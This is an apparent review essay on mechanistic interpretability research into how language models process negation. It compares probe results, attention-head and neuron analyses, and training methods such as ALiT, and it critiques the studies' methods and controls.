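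This account can explain why the early probes fail. The truth direction is proportional to $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and to $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. The dot product of these two is

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the dot product is negative, and a probe along the first direction labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If $t_G$ is longer, the dot product is positive, and the probe works on both affirmative and negated statements. For example, if $t_G$ has length 1, the dot product is −3 when $t_P$ has length 2 and 0.75 when $t_P$ has length 0.5. The early layers would resemble the first case and the middle layers the second.

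*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction to Qwen3-32B at layer 49. It perfectly separated true from false among affirmative statements and among negated ones. On 200 new statements, it still scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. Earlier researchers had reported that truth probes don't generalize to negated statements, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that this depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It tested the idea on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but used a lenient threshold for success, counting any AUROC above the chance level of 0.5.

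### Information that the answer does not use

Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers on negated statements about geography, using six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Laubrock scored both methods by d′, a measure of how well each separates true statements from false ones. It is zero for guessing and negative if the judgements tend to be the wrong way round.

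The probes separated the statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, so even the base models had the information needed to judge them. Yet several base models did not turn that information into the right answer when asked directly. Post-training corrected their answers.

A probe trained only on statements containing "not" can score perfectly even if the model has not combined the negation with the fact, because the probe can learn to detect whether the city and country match and then reverse the result. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements with the same direction is stronger evidence, because detecting only whether the city and country match would give the wrong result for one of the groups.

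To find out what post-training had changed, Laubrock exchanged activations between the base and post-trained versions of a model. From about the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the statement's vectors also contributed in the four models Laubrock examined, strongly in one. Combining layers from the two versions in one model showed that the weights responsible for the improvement were in the middle layers.

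## Does the model suppress the ruled-out answer or build a new one?

Once information about "not" has reached the final position, the model still has to produce a different answer. It could lower the score of the ruled-out answer until another ranks first, or raise the scores of suitable alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and argue that raising alternatives is the main mechanism. Yoon and colleagues also found both in Gemma 3-12B, but in their account the model does not derive the alternative from the answer it has to exclude.

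### Two hypotheses about "not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues state two hypotheses about how a model completes prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes everything related to X (animals) and then lowers the scores of those with property Y (amphibians). Under the construction hypothesis, the model first forms a representation of the whole phrase "not Y", then uses it together with X to promote right answers such as "dog".

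Earlier research gave some support to both ideas. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word they attend to, but Zhou and colleagues cite 2021 work by Geva and colleagues suggesting that models rely more on promotion than on suppression. Elhelo and Geva found some attention heads that map words to their antonyms and others that suppress the word they attend to.

The model's answers can't show whether it suppresses the ruled-out answer or builds a new one. Suppose every animal starts with a score of 5. Suppression subtracts 3 from each amphibian, while construction adds 3 to every other animal. Either way, "dog" ends up 3 ahead of "frog", and the model's preferences among animals are the same. The difference is internal, since only construction needs a vector that represents "not an amphibian".

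### What the middle attention layers write

Llama's accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when Zhou and colleagues switched off attention around layer 14 of 32. Middle layers mattered in Mistral too. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced negation to attention heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. Removing those heads weakened the model's sensitivity to every form of negation in the main test, but on a separate dataset of natural text, the same score moved slightly in the opposite direction.

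These ablations show where the model needs attention, but they don't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both require attention to bring information about Y to the final position. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs there to find out what information they carry. The output promoted "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". They also found signs of suppression. When Y was "Europe", the lowest-scoring tokens included "Europeans" and "european".

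To count such cases, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each attention layer from 10 to 18 in Llama. They then used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to identify which of these tokens related to "not Y". It flagged such a token in at least one layer for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the lowest-scoring tokens, it flagged words related to Y for more than 30% of the prompts. Both counts were highest at layer 14, and Mistral showed a similar trend.

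Zhou and colleagues then looked for MLPs that turn this output into an answer. They compared each MLP's contribution on the negated prompt with that on the affirmative prompt, and separately with that when attention was switched off. The MLPs in the top ten of both comparisons were roughly in layers 17 to 25. Sparse autoencoder latents in these layers sometimes promoted fitting answers. One latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source, and another promoted "plastic" and "litter" for things that are not biodegradable. The tokens that the latents lowered mostly made no sense, which Zhou and colleagues take as a further sign that construction is stronger than suppression.

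### How much do the matching tokens prove?

The annotator saw 90 tokens for each prompt, ten from each of nine layers, and one match was enough. If each token had an independent probability $p$ of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match would be

$$1-(1-p)^{90}.$$

This reaches 80% when $p$ is 1.8%, and 30% when $p$ is 0.4%. Real tokens are not independent, and the annotator had instructions to leave out doubtful cases. Still, the calculation shows that even a low rate of accidental matches could produce counts like these.

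Zhou and colleagues report no control for this test, so it is unclear how many matches are accidental. They could have run the same count on the affirmative prompts, where "indeed" replaces "not". "Solid" is closely associated with "gas", so a head that reads "gas" might promote "solid" whether or not the prompt contains a negation. An antonym head of the kind Elhelo and Geva found could do the same. If "solid" appeared as often with "indeed", it would not be evidence for a representation of "not gas". Another control would be to have the annotator compare each prompt's tokens with the "not Y" of a different prompt. The annotator's instructions gave "solid" for "not gas" as an example of a match, so its judgement on that case was not independent.

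The gap between 80% and 30% is also weak evidence about which mechanism is stronger. The annotator could accept a very wide range of matches, including any property incompatible with Y and any concept that strongly implies "not Y". The count of lowered tokens also misses one form of suppression. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "frog" in the affirmative prompt but only 1 in the negated prompt. Negation has reduced the head's contribution by 2, but the head still promotes "frog", so the word would not appear among the lowest-scoring tokens.

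The peak at layer 14 is better evidence, because accidental matches would not necessarily be most common in the layer where ablation does the most damage. But that layer may carry the most information about the topic, which would increase both the matches and the damage. The search for latents included the missing control, a comparison of negated with affirmative prompts, but it found readable latents for fewer than half of the prompts checked. There is reasonable evidence that middle-layer attention often promotes words that fit "not Y", but only weak evidence that building a new answer contributes more to the output than suppressing the ruled-out one.

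### Three changes in the later layers

Yoon and colleagues started with the layers after the point where they removed the negation signal, which in Gemma 3-12B are those after layer 24 of 48. They identified the heads whose attention changed most under negation and the neurons that contributed most to the new answer, and concluded that three things change at the final position.

Some attention heads retrieve the original answer less under negation. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", they attend less to "Spain" and so raise the score of "Madrid" by a smaller amount. Head L31H13 is the main example. This differs from copy suppression, which actively lowers a word's score.

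Other heads attend more to the words that set the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". They promote many answers of that kind without consistently favouring the one the model gives. For a question about colour, head 3 in layer 26 promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". These category heads could continue to promote city names even though the model is retrieving less about Spain.

Some MLP neurons promote particular candidates, such as "Paris" among capital cities. They tend to favour similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differ.

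The evidence for the category heads is mixed. In 36 examples covering 13 relations, head 8 in layer 25 raised the scores of suitable answers by an average of 0.081 without negation and 0.069 with it, so its support for the category did not grow under negation. When Yoon and colleagues removed this head's output, the original answer's log-probability rose by 1.47 and the alternative's fell by 0.49. If the head supported all cities equally, removing it should not have helped "Madrid" while hurting "Paris", so it seems to affect the choice between the two as well. Head 12 in layer 31 also has both effects, since its output supports suitable answers more under negation but the original answer less.

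### Restoring the heads and neurons

Yoon and colleagues tested whether these components cause the change of answer. They used the negated prompts from their route tests in Gemma 3-12B, all of which the model had answered with a suitable alternative. At the final position, they reset the top five heads, the top 256 neurons, or both to their values on the affirmative prompts. If the components help change the answer, this should move the model's preference back towards the original answer. The table gives the average change in each answer's log-probability and the share of the gap between the negated and affirmative prompts that each intervention closed.

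| Intervention | Original answer | Alternative | Difference closed | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Restore both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% | 2.2% |
| Double the neurons' change | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% | – |

The selected components clearly matter more than random ones from the same layers. Restoring both groups brought back the original answer in 56.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% without intervention. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 46.1%, so the two groups' contributions overlap, possibly because the neurons partly depend on the heads' output. Almost two thirds of the difference remained with both groups restored, so other components must also contribute.

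In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, the comparison was less clear for heads. Restoring the top five heads closed 29.5% of the difference, while restoring random heads closed 12.0%. For neurons, the corresponding figures were 22.0% and −0.3%.

These results don't show how much each of the three proposed changes contributes. The five heads restored in Gemma 3-12B include L31H13, which Yoon and colleagues associate with retrieval, and the two heads with mixed roles, from layers 25 and 31, so the 21.4% can't be credited to weaker retrieval alone. The neurons also vary with the question. When Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each relation, an average of only 21.5% of the top 256 were also in the overall top 256.

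### Do the candidate neurons promote or suppress?

When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' change under negation (last row of the table), the original answer's log-probability fell by 8.26, and that of an alternative such as "Paris" fell slightly. The alternative's log-probability should have risen if these neurons mainly promote it. They conclude that amplifying the neurons works mainly by suppressing the original answer.

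However, log-probabilities are a poor way to separate promotion from suppression, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "Madrid" 1%, and a neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves the other logits unchanged. "Paris" rises to about 97%, which adds only 0.5 to its log-probability. "Madrid" drops to 0.08%, which lowers its log-probability by 2.5. The log-probability of "Madrid" therefore changes more, even though the neuron only promotes "Paris".

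This can't fully explain the result, since promoting "Paris" alone would not make "Paris" less likely. Some other continuation must have become more likely, but probably not another answer of the right kind, because doubling the change strengthened the alternative relative to other candidates in its category. The doubled activations may have disturbed the model in other ways.

Comparing the alternative with other candidates is more informative than comparing it with the original answer. If the neurons only suppressed "Madrid", restoring their normal values would not affect the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". But Yoon and colleagues found that restoring them weakened the model's preference for its alternative over other candidates. The neurons therefore help determine which of the remaining answers the model prefers, whether or not they also suppress the original. Measuring the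 raw logits of "Madrid", "Paris" and several other cities would show how much the neurons affect the original answer and how much they affect the alternatives.

### The category stays while the preference moves

Yoon and colleagues also examined how these changes combine in the residual stream at the final position. They used distributed alignment search to look for four preference directions, which switch the answer within a category, such as from "Madrid" to "Paris", and four category directions, which should change the kind of answer, such as from a city to a sport. They trained the category directions on two sample answers from the other category at a time to avoid tying them to one answer.

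The directions were tested on 720 new pairs of affirmative questions. In Gemma 3-12B, swapping along the preference directions closed 32% to 38% of the gap between two answers, depending on the category, compared with at most 0.2% for random directions. Swapping along the category directions closed 74.3% of the gap between categories, with a wide 95% interval of 32.5% to 104.2%. When both questions came from the same category, this swap closed only 4.6% of the gap between their answers, so the category directions have little effect on which city the model chooses. The preference directions also worked better than random ones in the other three models, but closed only 9% to 14% of the gap in Llama.

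Negation left the category part of the activation largely the same but changed the preference part. As an invented example, suppose the activation has a value of 6 for "city" and a preference value of +4, where positive values favour "Madrid" and negative values favour "Paris". After negation, the values might be 5.8 and −1, so the model would still favour a city, but no longer "Madrid".

Within a category, the preference part tended to move in a similar direction even when the original answers differed. Shifting the activation in this direction favoured the answer the model most often gives to negated questions of that kind. This looks more like a push towards a default answer than a representation worked out from what the question excludes.

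The geometry alone does not prove that the category information still has the same effect under negation. Yoon and colleagues note that they validated the directions only on affirmative prompts. In the Gemma 3-12B tests, the category directions were also at a different layer (27) from the preference directions (38 to 44). Finding both at the same layer would make it clearer that one part of a vector stays constant while another changes.

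### Do the two accounts conflict?

Yoon and colleagues present their work as a closer look at the two processes that Zhou and colleagues described. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the prompts. The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is" names the class to exclude, and that class has many members. What remains after such an exclusion often has a name or an obvious example, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean", so the model can build something useful from the words "not Y".

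The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" excludes only Madrid, which the prompt does not name. Every other city is still a possible answer, so a representation of "not Madrid" would hardly help the model choose one. A general preference for cities and a default such as "Paris" would help more, and the category heads and candidate neurons seem to provide these.

But the accounts differ on whether the promoted answer depends on what the prompt excludes. A representation of "not Y" has to change with Y, or the model would give the same answer to "an animal that is not an amphibian" and "an animal that is not a mammal". The candidate neurons in Gemma promote similar answers whatever the original answer was, and the negation signal is also largely the same across questions. The smaller part of each shift that varies could carry information about what to exclude, but nobody has tested that.

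Yoon and colleagues could also have missed a constructed representation because of where they searched. Layer 14 of 32 in Llama is at about the same relative depth as layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, and their search for components began after layer 24. The studies also differ in that Zhou and colleagues used base models and Yoon and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones.

A direct test would use one model and keep the category fixed while changing the exclusion, with prompts such as "a European capital that is not Madrid", "a European capital that is not in Spain" and "a European capital that is not near the sea". It would compare the attention outputs and candidate neurons across these prompts and their affirmative versions. The cities these components promote should change with the exclusion if the model uses it to help build a new answer, but stay much the same if the model relies on weaker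 retrieval and a default.

### How people process "not"

Both papers compare their findings with research on people, but the human evidence does not fit either comparison neatly. Yoon and colleagues write that people retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude, whereas models merely suppress it. But *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008), one of the studies they cite for this, argues against such a two-step process. It measured a brain response that is larger when a word fits poorly, the same response measured in the 1983 experiment behind Ettinger's test.

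In natural sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", false words produced a larger response than true ones, just as they did without negation. The 24 readers had apparently taken "isn't" into account immediately. In odd sentences such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", true and false words produced similar responses. Nieuwland and Kuperberg do not rule out two steps in some circumstances, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the steps need not be strictly sequential. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is closer to the sentence about bulletproof vests than to the one about diving. The experiments also tested how people read statements, not how they answer negated questions, so they don't show that people would handle the models' task differently.

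Zhou and colleagues cite three other studies as support for construction, including one by Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. In that study, 78 people read phrases such as "not good" and moved a cursor to rate their meaning. The cursor first moved towards "good", then turned towards "bad" from about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, but never got as far as it did for "bad" itself. In brain recordings, the adjective was still recognisable after "not", but less clearly than in affirmative phrases. Zuanazzi and colleagues interpret this as negation weakening the adjective's representation, possibly by a suppression mechanism. In a commentary, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, note that the response to "good" after "not" was more like the response to "really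 good" than to "really bad".

The other two studies don't clearly support construction either. In *Does understanding negation entail affirmation?* (2006), people read sentences such as "this lawyer is not a shark". At first, the sentence made words like "vicious" easier to recognise, as it would without "not", but after a second it no longer did. This fading fits suppression at least as well as construction. The third study is by Papeo and colleagues (2016). *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations*, a review that favours suppression, cites work by Papeo's group among experiments in which negation reduced the effects of action words on the brain's motor system.

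People may process different kinds of negation differently. According to *Negation interacts with motivational direction in understanding action sentences*, "Petra did not clean the dishes" partly inhibits the idea of cleaning, while "the number is not even" leads people to infer that it is odd. With only two possibilities, excluding one identifies the other. "Not gas" is close to this case because it leaves few alternatives, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands.

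## Why do models fail on negation when the machinery is there?

A model can carry information about "not" to the final position and lower the affirmative answer's score, but still give that answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this failure to shortcut heads, late-layer attention heads that promote the affirmative answer even when the prompt is negated. Yoon and colleagues find that the components that change the answer when the model succeeds are also active when it fails, but respond too weakly.

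### Switching off late attention

In "An animal that is not an amphibian is", a shortcut head would read "amphibian" and raise the score of "frog" regardless of the "not". To test for such heads, Zhou and colleagues applied attention sink ablation to every layer from a chosen one onwards. This stops the final position from reading words such as "amphibian" but leaves the MLPs running. If the model then scores "dog" above "frog", attention in those layers must have been favouring "frog".

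They tried every starting layer in six models. The table gives accuracy on negated prompts, meaning how often the fixed right answer outscores the original one. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of the logit lens applied at its own best layer, which skips all later layers, including their MLPs.

| Model | Normal | Late attention off | Starting layer | All later layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
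| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 61.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 59.6% |

By the best starting layer, accuracy on affirmative prompts was almost normal, so the final position already had most of the information it needed about amphibians. Skipping the MLPs as well helped less, which suggests that late MLPs are still useful for negated prompts.

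In Llama, the harmful attention is close to the attention the model needs, which is around layer 14. Switching off a few neighbouring layers around layer 17 raised accuracy, while switching off much later layers had little effect.

Zhou and colleagues report the best layer for each model, chosen on the same 648 prompts they use to measure the gain, and mention no held-out set. This makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts. Suppose the ablation changed the outcome at random on 30% of the prompts. The standard error of the gain would then be roughly 2 percentage points if all 648 prompts were independent, or 4 if the four formats of each question always behaved alike. The gains of 17 points in Llama and 21 in Mistral are too large to come from chance in choosing the layer, but the gains of 8 to 9 points in the Qwen models are less certain. Testing on new prompts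 also matters because the effect of an ablation can reverse on a second dataset, as it did in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*.

The ablation also switches off whole attention layers, so it does not identify any individual shortcut head. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled heads one at a time after instructions such as "do not mention X". About 27% of heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30% made it less likely, with the strongest of both kinds in the middle layers. This fits the idea that heads compete, but the nearly even split could include many small effects that are noise. The forbidden word also appears in these prompts, so a head could promote it by copying it rather than by recalling a fact.

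### How the bias develops during training

An accuracy near 50% could mean that a model chooses between the two answers at random, or that it is biased towards the original answer but often overcomes the bias. To distinguish these, Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, which random guessing would not produce, then rose again and levelled off. Negation also shifted the model's scores in the right direction from early on, even while its answers were getting worse.

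Zhou and colleagues suggest that shortcut heads formed during the early fall in accuracy. However, they do not report switching off attention in these early copies of the model, so the curve shows a bias but not which components cause it. A model could produce the same curve without a separate group of shortcut heads, by learning facts before it learns to use "not". The formula from the NeQA study gives 50% accuracy for a model that knows nothing and 18% for the earlier example of a model that knows most answers but nearly always ignores "not". Accuracy returns to 50% once the model switches its answers on half of the negated questions.

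One could also check whether the fall coincides with a phase when the model relies on simple word associations. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during pretraining with the frequencies of word sequences and with similarity in meaning. The same comparison on negated prompts could show whether the link between "amphibian" and "frog" dominates at that point.

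Earlier results on training are mixed. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models on NeQA at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens and found no clear pattern. Their first test may have come too late to catch an early fall, and their statistical model assumed steady trends, so it could have missed a fall followed by a recovery. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), accuracy on NeQA dropped below chance in many model families only beyond about 10²² training operations. Most of the Pythia tests were below that threshold, since the largest model reached only about 2 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter and token.

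### The same changes, but smaller

Across 1,272 pairs of factual prompts, Yoon and colleagues compared Gemma 3-12B's successes, in which it replaced the original answer, with its failures, in which it repeated that answer. They measured how strongly attention head L31H13, which helps retrieve the original answer, attends to entity words such as "Spain".

| Outcome | Attention without negation | Attention with negation |
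|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| Answer repeated | 38.1% | 17.2% |

With negation, the head's attention to the entity falls by about three quarters in successes but only about half in failures. The two groups might contain different kinds of questions, so the researchers also looked at 150 questions that the model handled correctly with some negation expressions and incorrectly with others. For example, it might repeat "Madrid" after "isn't" but not after "is not". Attention to the entity was again higher in the failures, at 16.2% compared with 8.5%. Because the underlying fact is the same, this is good evidence that the strength of the response to negation matters.

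This comparison shows only a correlation. To test causation, Yoon and colleagues strengthened the changes on prompts where the model had repeated a correct original answer. They removed everything five heads brought from the entity words, doubled the change that negation causes in 256 MLP neurons, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model still repeated the original answer, which was 100% before the intervention because they selected only failures. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

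| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both | Both, random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 98.0% |

The components clearly affect the answer, but most of the effect comes from the neurons. In Gemma 3-12B, the five heads' reading of the entity can't be the main cause of repetition, because removing it entirely changed the answer in only about 5% of the failures. The measure also counts any new answer as an improvement, even an unsuitable one. In the earlier test on successful prompts, doubling the neurons' change also lowered the alternative's log-probability by 1.06 on average, equivalent to a drop of about two thirds in its probability, so some of the new answers here may be unsuitable.

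### Do failures start with stronger support for the original answer?

Models repeat their original answers more often when they are more confident in them. One explanation is that the heads retrieve confident answers more strongly, so the usual correction is not enough. Yoon and colleagues tested this by removing the same five heads' contributions from the entity words on affirmative prompts. The drop in the original answer's log-probability measures how much these contributions support it.

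In Gemma 3-12B, the support averaged 0.084 in successes and 0.047 in failures. The 95% interval for the difference, from −0.124 to 0.053, includes zero. Llama and Qwen also showed no clear difference. In Gemma 3-4B, the support was clearly weaker in failures, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

The support was also very small in Gemma 3-12B. A log-probability difference of 0.084 makes an answer only about 9% more likely, so most of the support for "Madrid" must come from elsewhere. Other heads or MLPs could supply more of it when the model fails, but the test did not cover them. Yoon and colleagues accept that stronger retrieval has not yet been shown to cause the link between confidence and repetition.

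### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues then used this diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). The method exaggerates the model's response to negation until a different answer ranks first, then trains the model to produce the exaggerated response directly.

A frozen copy of the model first processes the affirmative prompt $x$ and the negated prompt $x^{\text{neg}}$. ALiT takes the logits at the first token of the answer and extends the change between them by a factor $\beta$:

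$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\left[z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\right], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

At $\beta = 1$, this gives the model's normal logits on the negated prompt. ALiT then searches for the smallest $\beta$ at which some other token beats the original answer by a required margin. The margin equals the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the affirmative prompt, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction.

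Here is an example with invented logits.

| Answer | Affirmative | Negated | Target at β = 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | 4.7 |
| Paris | 6 | 7 | 8.7 |
| Rome | 5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

Negation lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1, but "Madrid" still leads. "Madrid" led by 4 on the affirmative prompt, so "Paris" has to lead by 4 on the negated one. Multiplying both changes by $\beta$ gives "Paris" a lead of $3\beta - 4$, which reaches 4 when $\beta$ is about 2.67. If "Madrid" had started at 8 instead of 10 and the changes were the same, "Paris" would need a lead of 2, and $\beta$ would be about 1.33.

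Softmax turns the target logits into a probability distribution $\tilde{p}$, and training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}})\,\|\,\tilde{p}\right) + 4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}.$$

The first term measures how far the trained model's predictions are from the target. The second penalises changes to its answers on affirmative prompts. ALiT caps $\beta$ at 20. If no value of $\beta$ can produce the required margin, ALiT keeps the model's normal negated logits as the target, so it can't correct a case in which negation moves the scores the wrong way.

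During training, ALiT uses the affirmative prompt to identify the original answer, which the model should avoid when the prompt is negated. After training, the model receives only the negated prompt.

### How does it compare with other training methods?

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 prompt pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative, chosen at random from the answers to other questions about the same relation. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer. All three also included the penalty for changing affirmative answers.

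In each table cell, the first number is for new PopQA questions and the second is for the other five datasets. Category preservation is the share of changed answers that are still of the right kind. Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

| Method | Answer change | Category preservation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% / 47% | 100% / 97% | 91% / 80% |
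| ALiT | 97% / 85% | 100% / 98% | 87% / 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% / 87% | 100% / 99% | 8% / 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100% / 89% | 54% / 58% | 75% / 84% |
| DPO | 100% / 99% | 43% / 53% | 74% / 84% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost eliminated repetition on PopQA, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. The share of cases with a new and suitable answer, approximated by multiplying the first two measures, was 54% for unlikelihood training and 43% for DPO, both below the untrained model's 58%. Unlikelihood training penalizes the original answer without specifying a replacement. DPO rewards making an alternative more likely relative to the original, which can happen even if both become less likely, as long as the original falls further.

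Supervised fine-tuning changed as many answers as ALiT and kept the right category, but the model gave nearly the same answer to every question of a given kind. This may be partly because the evaluation always took the most probable token. The training alternatives were chosen at random, so the model may have learned to give many cities almost equal probability. Even a slight preference for one city would then make it the answer every time. Sampling from the model's probabilities would show whether it had lost the other answers.

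Low diversity does little harm if "Paris" is a correct answer to most of the questions, but it matters when the question is about France. With supervised fine-tuning, the answer change rate rose from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer differed from the model's default, but fell from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two matched. For ALiT, Yoon and colleagues report rates of 67.1% and 40.2% in these two cases, respectively. These figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall rates of 97% and 85%, because an overall rate should lie between the rates of its two groups unless the averages use different weights, so it is unclear how well ALiT overcomes the default-answer problem.

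ALiT had little effect on general ability, with the average score on four standard benchmarks falling from 78.0% to 77.7%. But its success does not confirm the explanation that inspired it, because Yoon and colleagues did not examine the heads and neurons after training, and the model may have learned a different solution. They also did not compare ALiT with a version that uses the same margin for every question, which would show whether adapting the margin to confidence helps.

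### Are the two explanations compatible?

Let $S$ be the original answer's lead over an alternative on the affirmative prompt, and let $C$ be the amount by which negation reduces that lead. The model still prefers the original answer if

$$S - C > 0.$$

If the support $S$ is 4 and the correction $C$ is 3, subtracting 2 from $S$ or adding 2 to $C$ fixes the answer. Switching off late attention or strengthening the correction can therefore help whether the underlying problem is a strong shortcut or a weak correction, so the success of either intervention doesn't show which problem the model has.

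The two explanations can describe the same head. Suppose a head attends less to "Spain" under negation but still enough to promote "Madrid". It counts as a shortcut head because it promotes the wrong answer, and as an example of weak correction because its attention has not fallen far enough. Yoon and colleagues say their account differs from that of Zhou and colleagues because it locates the fault in the negation mechanism itself, not in competition from a separate mechanism. That distinction holds only if some heads promote the original answer without responding to "not" at all.

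Late layers can also both help and harm negation. *How Language Models Compute Negation* found that these layers shift the prediction away from the original answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by switching off late attention. Both results can be true, because useful MLPs and heads can operate alongside harmful heads in the same layers.

Results from a related study can seem to fit either explanation. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a certain word and compared prompts on which that word was similarly likely without the instruction. When the word had been at least 80% likely, the instruction lowered its probability by 90 percentage points on prompts where the model avoided it, but by only 19 where the model used it anyway. Part of this gap arises because failure is defined as using the word, and a model that uses the word must have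 given it a fairly high probability.

In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. Without the instruction, the contributions were almost the same in both groups, so the difference comes from how the late layers respond to the instruction, and more from the MLP than from attention. This supports weak correction as the explanation. However, the instruction names the word to avoid, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not mention Madrid.

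Late layers can also override a better intermediate answer in tasks without negation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-3B had to count the characters in a word, its final layers moved probability away from the correct answer. Both attention and MLPs contributed, so shortcuts may not be limited to attention heads.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations for negation failures by comparing successes and failures on questions with the same relation and negation expression, measuring every late head and MLP instead of a selected few. The shortcut explanation predicts that components that hardly respond to "not" support the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. The weak-correction explanation predicts similar support in both cases, but a smaller change under negation in failures.

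The researchers could then intervene on the failures, either by reducing the support from unresponsive components or by raising the correction, in each case to its average level in successes. Staying within the normal range would be more informative than switching off all late attention or doubling a change, because those interventions may correct an answer without removing the cause of the mistake. The researchers should choose the components and layers on one set of questions and test them on another, and they should count a new answer only if it is suitable.

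## What does an attention pattern show, and what does it leave out?

An attention pattern plotted as a heatmap is easy to misread as a ranking of which words mattered. For example, if a head at "of" gives most of its weight to "Colosseum", a reader may conclude that the model chose "Italy" because of the building. Researchers argued in 2019 and 2020 about whether such readings explain a model's output. The same question applies to negation, where a central finding is that some heads attend less to words such as "Spain" when a question contains "not".

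### Weight and contribution

A token's effect depends on its transformed vector as well as its attention weight. The table shows an invented attention head at the final position of the Colosseum prompt. The third column gives how much each token would add to the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" if it had a weight of 1.

| Token | Weight | Effect at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
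| First token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "Colosseum" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

"Colosseum" has a ninth of the first token's attention weight but contributes more than five times as much. The pattern also doesn't show the sign of the effect. In GPT-2 small, name movers and copy suppression heads all attend to "Mary", but their effects have opposite signs.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how far weight and contribution diverge in BERT. They compared each weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that token $j$ adds to the head's output,

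$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average. For ordinary words, it was also almost unrelated to the weight (a rank correlation of −0.06), so the weight is a rough guide to how much such a word contributes.

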